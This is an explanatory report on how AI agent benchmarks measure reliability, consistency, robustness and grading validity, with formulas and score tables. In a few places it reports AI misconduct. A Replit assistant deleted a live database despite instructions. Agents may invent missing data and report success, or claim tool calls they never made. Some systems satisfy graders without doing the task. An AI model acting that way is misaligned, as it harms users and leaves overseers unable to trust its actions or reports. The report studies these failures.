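| Low | 35.0% |
| Default | 23.8% |
| High | 8.1% |

The right baseline for Sonnet is therefore 31.2%. Default noise lowered its score by about 7 points in this experiment, or about 4 if we compare the baseline with its 27.7% in the main results. These scores seem to come from single runs of 160 scenarios, with standard errors of up to 4 points, so chance could explain part of the 7-point drop. It could also explain why Sonnet did slightly better with low noise than with none, but the fall to 8.1% at the highest noise level is much too large for chance to explain.

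The experiment covers only Sonnet. GPT-5 (high) had the best Noise score, 35.4%, but there is no baseline on the same scenarios to show how much the noise lowered it.

### Agents working through other agents

Agent2Agent uses the same 160 scenarios, so Sonnet's baseline is again 31.2%. Its score fell slightly, to 27.9%, when it had to send requests to other agents instead of using the apps itself.

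In the main results, the same model played every agent. The paper also reports results for teams that mixed Sonnet with Llama 4 Maverick, a weaker model. Agents completed 8.5% of scenarios with Llama in every role and 29.3% with Sonnet in every role. The two mixed teams scored 16.2% and 18.3%, so a better model helped whether it gave the instructions or carried them out. The mixed teams' scores are swapped between the paper's text and its table, so the results don't establish which role matters more.

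### Scores from 2026

Two studies from the second half of 2026 tested newer models on some of the splits. The table shows single-attempt scores, in percent, with GPT-5 (high) for comparison.

| Model and scaffold | Execution | Search | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), ReAct, 2025 | 69.2 | 79.6 | 51.9 | 40.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, OpenClaw, August 2026 | 79.4 | 84.0 | 58.0 | 63.9 | – |
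| Gemini 3 Flash, ReAct, October 2026 | 50.0 | 84.4 | – | 28.1 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, POrchestra, October 2026 | 56.3 | 90.6 | – | 31.3 | 37.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, POrchestra, October 2026 | 59.4 | 87.5 | – | 46.9 | 28.1 |

Caciolai and colleagues tested Opus 4.7 on four splits, where it averaged 71.3%, compared with 60.3% for GPT-5 (high) on the same splits. The largest gain was on Adaptability. The 82.7% average for Opus 4.7 in their main table is a pass@3 score and should not be compared with the 2025 scores. Even the single-attempt scores may be slightly too high, because they exclude runs in which the agent barely started.

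The other new scores come from Feng and colleagues, who built POrchestra, a system of delegating agents. Its best average on the splits they used was 55.5%, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The scores go up in steps of 1/32, which suggests that each split had 32 tasks. If so, the standard error is about 8 points for most of the Time and Adaptability scores, so small differences between systems mean little.

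Gemini 3 Flash, a fast model, scored 25.0% on Time with ReAct, about three times the best score from 2025. If the clock worked the same way in both studies, agents have become much better at meeting deadlines, though they still miss most of them. Neither study included Noise or Agent2Agent, so neither gives an overall score to compare with GPT-5's 42.1%.

### Did the scaffold hold the agents back?

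The 2025 scaffold allowed one tool call at a time. *ARE* acknowledges that this may make some Time scenarios impossible, because they need several actions at almost the same moment. A low score on those scenarios might be due more to the scaffold than to the model.

Froger and colleagues answered this objection by testing a second scaffold that could make several calls at once. It saved GPT-5 (low) more than seven minutes per Execution scenario, but it barely changed the Time scores:

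| Model | Time, one call at a time | Time, parallel calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 8.1% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 5.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5 (low) | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.2% | 2.0% |

The Gaia2 team concluded that the limits came from the models and not from the scaffold, but the experiment supports only the narrower claim that parallel calls alone do not help much. Both scaffolds could still share other weaknesses. For example, the main scaffold discarded a model's reasoning after each step, which the team admits may not suit GPT-5 or Claude. Having to work out its plan again at every step may also slow a model down.

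Feng and colleagues found stronger evidence that the scaffold matters. They ran Gemini 3 Flash in eight scaffolds, and its Time score ranged from zero to 37.5% (12 of 32 tasks). The original scaffold, ReAct, was in the upper half of this range, so it was a reasonable choice, but a different one could still have changed the 2025 scores considerably.

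## How consistent are agents when a task is repeated or disturbed?

Most of the scores so far are averages, which don't show whether an agent that cancels the right order once would do it again. To find out, researchers run each task several times. They also reword the request or make a tool fail to see whether the agent still gets the right result.

### Two ways to count repeated trials

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and its trials are independent. It fails k trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so its chance of succeeding at least once is:

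pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Its chance of succeeding every time is:

pass^k = pᵏ

For k attempts at each task, a benchmark reports the average chance that all of them succeed and the average chance that at least one does. When k is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. In Anthropic's example, an agent succeeds 75% of the time. Its chance of three successes in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%, while its chance of at least one success in three attempts is 98%.

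The example treats every task as equally hard for the agent. These three imaginary agents all have an average success rate of 75%:

| Agent | pass@3 | pass^3 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 75% of the time on every task | 98% | 42% | 6% |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, and half the time on the rest | 94% | 56% | 50% |
| Always succeeds on three-quarters of the tasks, and never on the rest | 75% | 75% | 75% |

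The agent in the bottom row may be the easiest to work with, because a user can learn which tasks not to give it. But a user can't tell from the average success rate alone which kind of agent it describes. Raising that average to the power k gives only the lowest possible value of pass^k.

Researchers don't know p, so they run each task n times and count the successes, c. Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain only successes:

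pass^k ≈ C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. If an agent succeeds in four of five trials, 4 of the 10 possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. Cubing 4/5 would give 51%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average. The estimate for pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k).

The pass^k estimate for a single task is rough when k is close to n, the number of trials. *AgentWorld* (2026) describes an agent that succeeded in eight of ten trials, for which the formula gives a pass^8 of 2.2%. One more success would have raised the estimate to 20%. An agent with a true success rate of 80% has a pass^8 of about 17%. Averaging over many tasks makes these jumps smaller.

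*AgentWorld* interprets the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. That is true only if all eight ask for the same thing, because pass^k measures repeated attempts at one task. If three users each bring a randomly chosen task, every agent in the table has a 42% chance of satisfying all three.

### What repeated runs have found

In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single trial, but its pass^8, the chance of completing a task in all eight of eight trials, was just under 25%. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o must have been dependable on some tasks and erratic on others. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to 0 and the simulated customer's to 1, so much of the variation probably came from the customer's wording.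 That wording would vary in real conversations too.

The closest recent comparison is an earlier version of Princeton University's results for 13 agents. Each agent made five attempts at the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench that have no known faults. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the original consistency formula gave a task credit only if the agent passed all five trials or failed all five, so the scores show how many tasks met that condition. The most accurate agent succeeded in 83.1% of its trials and had consistent outcomes on 20 tasks. It therefore passed all five trials on between 17 and 20 of the 26 tasks, a pass^5 of 65% to 77%.

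Two other agents would rank nearly equal on an ordinary leaderboard, with accuracies of 67.7% and 65.4%, but the first had the same outcome in all five trials on 14 tasks and the second on only 8.

Agents are less dependable on newer and harder tests. Sierra reports that GPT-5.2 succeeded in all four trials on only 9.3% of the company's banking tasks. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) repeated WebArena three times with an agent that kept no memory between tasks. *ORAgentBench* (2026) also repeated its tests three times, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code on the kind of planning and scheduling problems that companies solve with mathematical models. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) gave a Claude Sonnet model five attempts at each of 87 tasks.

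| Test | Trials per task | Average success | At least one success | Every trial succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra's banking tasks | 4 | 25.5% | – | 9.3% |
| WebArena | 3 | 54.8% | 65.4% | 43.3% |
| *ORAgentBench* | 3 | – | 43.9% | 13.1% |
| *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* | 5 | 19.3% | 27.6% | 13.8% |

On WebArena, the agent succeeded every time on about two-thirds of the tasks it solved at least once. The share was half for the Sonnet model and 30% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 11 of the 34 hard problems in *ORAgentBench* at least once, but only one in all three trials.

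Results are similar for everyday office work. The data company Toloka tested 18 models on routine business tasks in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*. GPT-5.5 came first, completing 52% of the tasks in all five trials, while Sonnet 4.6 completed 36%.

A single run can be very misleading about how well an agent performs a task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports that a Qwen model earned 80% of the credit on an expense claim in one run and 10% in another. A Gemini model earned 10% twice and then 70%. The paper attributes these swings to early differences that carry through a long job. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) ran 432 combinations of task and agent setup five times each, and attributes about 54% of the variation in scores to chance differences between runs. If two setups are run only once each, the difference in their scores may therefore be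 due to chance.

### Princeton's measures of reliability

Engineers who certify aircraft or nuclear plants ask for more than a good average. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed four of their concerns and turned them into scores between 0 and 1:

- Consistency is how similar repeated trials are. For outcomes, each task scores (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of trials that succeeded. With five trials, a task scores 1 for five successes or none, 0.36 for four or one, and 0.04 for three or two. The team averages this with the similarity of the agent's actions and of its costs.
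- Robustness is accuracy under a disturbance divided by ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1. The disturbances are tool faults, changes in data formats, and rewordings of the request.
- Predictability is how well the agent's confidence matches its results. After each task, the agent rates its confidence, c, from 0 to 1. The score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
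- Safety is 1 minus the share of tasks with a rule violation multiplied by the violations' average severity. A language model finds the violations and rates how serious they are.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety is reported separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on GAIA's 165 validation questions and the 26 airline tasks. Each model attempted every task five times, using one scaffold per benchmark. They set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, so the agents might be less consistent in normal use.

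The table shows three of the models. Their GAIA scores come from Princeton University's results table, and their τ-bench scores come from the university's pages *Agent: GPT-5.5*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GAIA** | | | |
| Accuracy | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
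| Consistency | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Robustness | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Predictability | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| **τ-bench airline** | | | |
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Safety | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
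| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

On GAIA, agents tended to use the same kinds of tools across trials but in a different order, and their costs varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can approach a task in more ways, so its trials differ more. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

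### Has reliability risen as fast as accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The results on GAIA support this better than those on τ-bench. From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, accuracy on GAIA closed 57% of the gap to a perfect score, while reliability closed 32%. On τ-bench, accuracy closed 74% of the gap and reliability closed 63%.

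The scoring explains part of the slow rise. Claude 3 Haiku got nearly everything wrong on GAIA and still had a reliability score of 0.69, because an agent that always fails counts as consistent. Its outcome consistency was 0.84, the same as an agent with 79.2% accuracy. A weak model thus starts with a high score and has little room to improve. If it starts to solve tasks some of the time, its consistency falls, even though most users would prefer the improved model. pass^k avoids this problem because it counts only repeated successes.

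The predictability score has the opposite bias and can rise just because accuracy does. An agent with 50% accuracy that reports 50% confidence after every task scores 0.75. With 80% accuracy and 80% confidence after every task, it would score 0.84, even though its confidence would still not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Two of the team's other measures separate these effects. Calibration measures how closely an agent's average confidence matches its average accuracy. On GAIA, it rose from 0.38 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.88 for GPT-5.5. Discrimination is the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. It rose only from 0.73 to 0.76. GPT-5.5's confidence is therefore a much better guide to its overall failure rate, but hardly a better guide to which attempts failed.

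Reliability needs a separate measure while agents remain imperfect, because two agents with the same accuracy can differ in whether a user can foresee their failures. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, which would make the separate measure unnecessary. But they argue that current agents are far from perfect and that researchers keep making the tests harder.

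### Rewording the request

To test rewording, the Princeton team had GPT-4o write five versions of each request as a hurried user might, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The median agent kept 82% of its accuracy on GAIA. At each model's own ratio, GPT-5.5 would fall from 62.8% to about 57%, and GPT-5.2 from 33.2% to about 24%. The most accurate agents were not always the least affected by rewording, since one with 68.5% accuracy kept only 77% of it.

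Rewording tasks lowered scores less on τ-bench than on GAIA, and most leading models' scores fell only slightly. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has only a few tools, so it usually still makes the right calls. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can lead to a different web search, and the agent may never return to the right path.

Some of the drop on GAIA may be due to rewordings that changed the question, since GAIA's questions are carefully worded and a casual paraphrase can easily alter what they ask. One of the paper's examples asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, according to "the most recent census data available". A reworded version names France and Paris, which removes two steps, and asks only for "recent census data", which could allow a different answer. GPT-4o was told to keep all the information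 when rewording, but the only automatic content check the paper describes removed versions shorter than 10 characters.

### Making tools fail

The same study made tools fail at random, mostly with timeouts, server errors and messages that the agent had made too many requests. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy. The other, GPT-5.2, kept 62%, equivalent to a fall from 33.2% to about 21%. It lost no accuracy on τ-bench.

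The experiment can't establish that agents handle faults as well as these results suggest. The injector starts a fault on 20% of calls, but in the published pseudocode it then retries the call itself up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. A fault reaches the agent only if all three retries fail, which happens on 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2%, of calls. An agent that makes 20 calls therefore has roughly a one-in-three chance of encountering at least one fault. By comparison, 10% of calls fail in Gaia2's Noise split.

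Most of the faults were also easy to notice. A timeout, for example, produces an error message. Only about one fault in ten returned missing or garbled data, and none returned a believable wrong answer.

The ratio also doesn't show how the agents responded to a fault. An agent might retry, switch to another search engine, treat the error as proof that no results exist, or invent the missing information and report success. The last two can affect an accuracy score in the same way, although a user would find an invented result much harder to catch.

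Two other studies look at less obvious faults. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) inserts wrong content, delays and malformed data between an agent and its tools, and concludes that larger models do not tolerate these faults better. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) replaces an argument in a tool call with one that is wrong but valid. For example, if an airline agent's call is changed to look up another passenger's reservation, the tool returns a real record and no error. The study measures the damage by comparing each altered run with an unaltered run of the same task. It also counts cases where an agent reports using a tool it never called.

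### Can retries and checks make up for inconsistency?

An inconsistent agent can still be useful if someone can tell which attempts worked. A programmer can run an agent three times on the same bug and keep a version that passes the tests. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents that deal with customers.

Retries have a limited effect because some tasks are beyond the agent's ability. On WebArena, three attempts raised the agent's success rate from 54.8% to 65.4%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, the rate would have risen to 91%.

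The check also limits how much retries help. Suppose an agent is right 75% of the time on every task, and the check accepts 95% of correct results and 20% of wrong ones. Of every 1,000 attempts, it accepts about 712 correct results and 50 wrong ones, so 6.6% of the accepted results are wrong. Retrying after each rejection produces more accepted results, but the same share of them will be wrong.

An agent's own confidence is often a poor guide to whether it succeeded. Rabanser and colleagues found that on τ-bench, most models' confidence did not help predict success. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could identify their own failures, and only modestly well. Taking a majority vote among several attempts requires no checker, but it doesn't help on a task that the agent gets right only half the time.

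None of these methods can undo a harmful action. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant made by the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They argue that tests like theirs could have given early warning, although they did not test that assistant. Retrying adds to the danger, because if each attempt at a job has a 1% chance of deleting something important, three attempts have a chance of nearly 3%.

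Retrying can be harmful even after an ordinary fault. If a refund request times out, the refund may already have gone through, and a second request could pay the customer twice. The agent should look up the order before trying again.

A person who approves each action before it takes effect can catch many of these mistakes, and Rabanser and colleagues think this is why coding assistants became popular despite being unreliable. They argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a good assistant but should not work unsupervised. If no person is available, a company can have the agent work on a copy of its database and apply only the results that pass a check. The company can't rehearse a customer conversation this way because, as Yao and colleagues point out, a real agent has only one chance to serve the customer.

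## When does an interactive benchmark give a wrong score?

Repeated trials show how much a score varies by chance, but they can't correct for a faulty task or grader, because the fault affects every trial. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set two conditions for a trustworthy score. Task validity means an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to measure. Outcome validity means the grader passes every successful trial and no others.

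In the earlier example of order 1041, a broken cancel button or a missed database reset would be a task validity problem. A grader that treated the agent's final message as proof of success would be an outcome validity problem.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned these conditions into a checklist. Ten items cover task validity, such as whether researchers clear leftover data between trials. The items on outcome validity depend on the kind of grader. Thirteen items cover reporting, such as whether the developers publish a trivial agent's score.

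The team collected benchmarks from model announcements and reports that eight AI companies published between January 2024 and March 2025, and added benchmarks that had won conference awards. Of the 17 agent benchmarks they found, they assessed ten, including GAIA, WebArena, OSWorld, τ-bench and SWE-bench Verified, and gave each benchmark a point for every item it met. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting.

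A flaw may affect one task or a third of them, so the team also measured what some of the flaws did to scores:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | Doing nothing passes some tasks | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and a lenient model judge | Scores 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests try too few kinds of input | Correctness 31 points too high |
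| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after release | One agent's score 28 points too low |

The OSWorld figure covers only the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser, 13 of which were broken. Even if the agent had passed all 13, its score on the full 369 tasks would have risen by only 3.5 points.

The checklist is better for finding missing precautions than for showing whether precautions worked, so a benchmark can do well on it and still be unsound. Zhu and colleagues gave GAIA credit for checking its reference answers, but the 2026 audit described earlier found faults in 27 of its 165 validation questions. They also gave it credit for an environment that doesn't change, although agents search the live web to answer its questions.

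### Passing by doing nothing

As the refund example showed, an agent passes some τ-bench tasks if it leaves the database unchanged, even with empty replies. These tasks make up 38% of the original airline set (19 of 50) and 6% of the retail set. An agent that did nothing therefore scored higher on the airline tasks than GPT-4o, which scored 35.2% in the launch tests.

Zhu and colleagues call this a 38% overestimate of performance, but that is true only for an agent that does nothing. An agent that looks up the ticket, applies the policy and refuses deserves to pass. The tasks also detect some real mistakes. GPT-4o scored below 38%, so it must have failed some of them, probably by making changes it should have refused.

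Publishing the score that an agent gets by doing nothing would help readers interpret other agents' scores. Suppose an agent scores 69% on a benchmark where doing nothing scores 38%. If it passed all the tasks that require no change, it completed only half of the tasks that require one, because (69 − 38) ÷ (100 − 38) = 0.5.

WebArena's text matching causes a smaller error. For many questions, the grader passes any reply that contains the reference text. If the question is which customer placed the largest order in May, a reply that names the right customer and four others would pass, even though it doesn't tell the user which of the five is correct. WebArena also has questions with no valid answer, and its language-model judge accepted an empty reply to those. An error of up to 5.2% can change the order of agents with similar scores, but it won't make a weak agent look strong.

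### Good work marked as a failure

Graders can also reject good work. In the τ²-bench flight task mentioned earlier, the grader failed Claude Opus 4.5 after it used a loophole in the policy, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the user.

The customer would probably think that verdict was wrong. But an airline might not want its agents to look for gaps in its rules, and could reasonably call the trial a failure. Anthropic makes the model, so it isn't a neutral judge. Still, an airline that objects to a loophole should close it in the policy, since an agent can't follow a rule that nobody has written. Anthropic recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and experts could easily disagree about this one.

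The checklist would not have caught the problem. One item is whether the reference includes every final state a successful agent could reach. Zhu and colleagues gave the original τ-bench credit for this item because they judged that each task had a single correct outcome. Reviewers may not think of every solution, and more capable agents are more likely to find the ones they missed.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often such errors occur, using 150 trials that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models judged every trial from its screenshots and actions, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of the trials, including all those on which the models disagreed.

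| Benchmark | Failures checked | Good work rejected | Broken task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 |

15.3% of the failures were not the agent's fault. In one WebArena trial, the grader rejected the agent's correct list of the five posts that recommended a single book. An OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery data.

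If an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks and these rates apply to its 40 failures, about four of the failures are really successes and two are on broken tasks, so its corrected score is 64 out of 98, or about 65%. The rates for single benchmarks are much less certain. WebArena's rate of 22% comes from only 23 trials, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 42%. The audit also looked only at failures, so some of the agent's 60 passes might be wrong too.

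Most failing scores are still correct. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) examined 102 failed runs by GPT-5.5 on a smaller version of WebArena and found that the main causes included endless scrolling, unfinished searches and answers given too early.

### Corrected editions

#### WebArena Verified

*WebArena Verified* checks all 812 of WebArena's tasks, clarifies ambiguous instructions and repairs graders that didn't fit their tasks. It replaces loose text matching with comparisons that depend on the type of answer, so a grader can treat "$1,200.00" and "1200" as the same price without accepting a list of guesses. For tasks that change something on the site, the new graders check the site's stored data. The agent also has to report its result in a fixed format with an explicit status.

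These changes reduced wrongly failed trials by about 11% for the one agent the developers tested. This figure doesn't show how much overall scores should rise, because stricter text matching also removes undeserved passes.

The graders use the agent's reply and a recording of the browser's network traffic, according to ServiceNow's *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark*. Researchers can therefore regrade old runs without restarting the websites, according to ServiceNow's documentation.

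A corrected grader can introduce new errors. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent, Baya, that can create a requested forum post without sending the browser request that the new grader uses as evidence. The grader would then fail the agent even though the post exists. Baya's developers went back to WebArena's original graders for such tasks but kept the corrected instructions.

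#### OSWorld-Verified

OSWorld's developers spent more than 400 hours checking it before its release in 2024, but over the next 15 months companies and other users reported about 300 problems. A team of about ten people spent roughly two months fixing them. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that websites had changed their layout or begun blocking bots, and that bookings had become impossible because their dates had passed. Some instructions were unclear, and some graders accepted only one of several correct solutions.

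One task, for example, is to join two spreadsheet files, but the instructions don't specify what to do with the second file's header row. The new grader accepts any sensible treatment. Another task is to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, and the grader accepts the result whether or not the empty line between them is also double-spaced.

The lab mostly changed graders and left the instructions alone, to keep scores as comparable as possible. It then reran the leading agents, and the best scored 60.8%. Comparing that with older scores wouldn't isolate the effect of the corrections, because the lab had also moved the test to different computers, and a machine's speed can change the result.

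The trials that Dong, Ma and colleagues checked came from this corrected edition, and 10 of the 57 failures were still scored wrongly. "Verified" in a benchmark's name therefore means that people have looked for errors and fixed those they found. The remaining errors can still matter, especially when leading agents fail only 10% to 15% of the tasks.

### The case against a single pass or fail

Even an accurate grader may provide too little information. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) rescored published runs from eight benchmarks. They grouped agents that a benchmark can't reliably tell apart into tiers, and found two problems with grading each trial as a pass or a failure.

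#### Too coarse

The top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified are within 3.6 points of each other and form one tier. With 500 tasks, the statistical test used to compare them can reliably detect a difference of about 6 points, but neighboring agents are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

Grading errors are much larger than the score gaps between neighboring agents in the ranking. For the median agent, a stronger set of software tests rejected 17.7% of the code changes that had originally passed. Applying the stronger tests to the top 30 agents reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighboring pairs that had different scores. Randomly deleting the same share of passes also reversed about eight pairs, so the order of neighbors was already mostly noise. The stronger tests did help identify the top tier, which they narrowed from 23 agents to five.

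#### Capped at the reference

A pass-or-fail grader also gives no credit for exceeding the required standard. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests in which better solutions earn more points. Its official score separates the top ten models into three tiers. When Dong, Zhan and Hu counted a run as a pass if it matched the median human contestant, five models passed 39 contests and the top ten fell into one tier. Nearly half of all runs beat the median contestant, but the pass-or-fail score did not record by how much.

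A harder pass mark doesn't solve this. The table compares scoring rules on 46 models released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later:

| Scoring rule | Tiers in earlier top ten | Earlier models with zero on every contest | Tiers in later top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at the median human's level | 1 | 9% | 1 |
| Pass at the contest winner's level | 1 | 89% | 2 |
| Partial credit up to the median human | 2 | 0% | 1 |
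| Graded credit beyond the median human | 2 | 0% | 3 |

The winner's level separates the newest models somewhat but gives almost all the earlier ones zero, so it can't measure how much models have improved. Partial credit helps separate only the weaker models, and separating the strongest requires credit for results above the human level.

The same loss of information occurs in Terminal-Bench 2.0. In one task, the agent must speed up a slow database query. The grader measures how long the new query takes, compares the time with a limit, and then discards the measurement. Dong, Zhan and Hu reran 13 tasks of this kind and kept the measurements. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tied by pass rate. On a task to speed up a financial calculation, all three passed every time, but Opus 5's median solution was 10.9 times as fast as the starting code, while the other two models' were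 1.3 times as fast. Each model ran each task only three times, so the differences on individual tasks are more convincing than any overall ranking.

#### The proposed score

The authors propose to grade each task in two parts. A gate, G, is 1 if the result is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. The other part measures quality, J, such as running time, against a baseline and a strong reference solution:

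s = G × min(3, max(0, log(J ÷ J_base) ÷ log(J_ref ÷ J_base)))

Suppose the original query takes 8 seconds and an expert's version takes 2. An agent's query scores 0 if it takes 8 seconds, 0.5 if it takes 4, 1 if it takes 2, and 1.5 if it takes 1. At 0.1 seconds the formula would give about 3.2, but the score is capped at 3. A query that returns the wrong rows scores 0 at any speed.

The logarithm gives every halving of the time the same credit, and the result is the same whether time is measured in seconds or minutes. The cap prevents a single task from dominating the average. Without it, one task in a benchmark of code speedups would account for a third of the total score, because the expert had improved the code by only 0.1% and any larger improvement looked enormous by comparison. Cost is reported separately because combining it with quality on ALE-Bench produced a ranking that mostly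 reflected price.

The proposal suits only some agent benchmarks. About 20% of Terminal-Bench 2.0's tasks compare a measured quantity with a limit. The authors found none in samples of 20 to 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified and τ²-bench. A task such as canceling an order is either done or not, so there is no degree of success to measure.

Graded credit also didn't always separate models better. On MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions, pass-or-fail scoring separated the top ten into four tiers, while graded credit separated them into only three. The strongest evidence for the method comes from ALE-Bench, where the authors had to estimate the release dates of many models.

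### What graded credit might reward wrongly

A graded score based only on speed can reward a faster query even if it uses more memory or is too complicated to maintain. The log scale also gives the same credit for cutting a query from 8 seconds to 4 as for cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1, though few users would notice the second improvement.

When a benchmark averages scores, high scores on some tasks can hide failures on others. An agent that matches the reference on three tasks averages 1, and so does an agent that scores 0 on two of them and 3 on the third, although most users would prefer the first agent. Dong, Zhan and Hu therefore report the share of acceptable results before the average quality, and readers need both numbers.

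Partial credit for unfinished work has a different weakness. OSWorld-Verified now grades some documents from 0 to 1 by their similarity to a reference. If the task is to correct one line of a 50-line document, an untouched copy already matches 98% of the lines, so a simple similarity score would reward an agent that did nothing, much as τ-bench's refusal tasks do. The baseline in the formula above would prevent this by setting the untouched document's score to zero, but it wouldn't identify partial work that leaves the user worse off, such as the incorrect expense claim described earlier.

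Some systems can satisfy a grader without doing the task, and they gain more from this when the score can keep rising above the pass mark. The formula therefore depends on a reliable gate, which is at least as hard to design as a good pass-or-fail grader.

### Scores from different set-ups

Two accurate scores may still not be comparable. Dong, Zhan and Hu examined the reports that seven AI companies published with 57 leading models. In each report, only about a third of the agent results used the same benchmark, version, set of tasks and scaffold as the results for the company's previous leading model.

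WebArena shows how quickly the differences accumulate. Besides the original and corrected editions, at least three other versions are in use:

- Baya's developers used 581 tasks, with the corrected instructions and a mixture of old and new graders.
- *Web$hell* (2026) reports results on 789 tasks, because its authors couldn't download the Wikipedia data for the other 23.
- *Surfer 2* (2025) describes an agent whose developers made their own corrections to the tasks and used language models to judge answers.

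The missing 23 tasks matter little, because an agent that passes 60% of the other 789 would score between 58% and 61% on all 812. The effect of the changes that Surfer 2's developers made to the grading is harder to estimate. They made it stricter for 176 tasks that had used loose text matching and more lenient for 45 that had required an exact match. Both changes are defensible, but they mean that the developers graded their own agent by different rules from those used for its rivals.

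Evaluators also disagree about what counts as one model's work. Some services pass a request to a second model if the first refuses it. According to *Accelerate Bench* (2026), the evaluation company Vals AI publishes two Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores for Claude Opus 5, one that includes the second model's successes and one that counts those tasks as failures. Artificial Analysis counts the second model's attempts like any others in its coding index.

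#### Harbor's parity checks

Harbor is a software library that runs many benchmarks in a common format. Each task consists of an instruction, an environment, tests and a reference solution. Researchers who want to run 22 agents on 80 benchmarks need 102 connections with Harbor, one for each agent and one for each benchmark. Without a common format, they may have to write 1,760, one for each pairing of an agent with a benchmark.

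Converting a benchmark can accidentally change its difficulty. Shi and colleagues therefore run parity experiments, in which the same agent, with the same model and settings, attempts both the original benchmark and the Harbor version several times. They then compare the average scores, allowing for chance variation. An automated reviewer and then junior and senior human reviewers also check each conversion.

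If scores match before and after the conversion, researchers have some evidence that it didn't make the benchmark easier or harder. Matching scores don't show that the benchmark is valid, because an accurate copy of a faulty grader will give the same wrong scores. Average scores can also match by chance even when scores on individual tasks differ.

The checks missed at least one serious fault. Shi and colleagues reviewed tasks that leading models rarely passed and found four from Gaia2 whose Harbor versions never triggered the events the verifier was waiting for, so every trial ran out of time whatever the agent did. According to Anthropic, a task that a leading model fails in every one of many trials is more likely to be broken than too hard.

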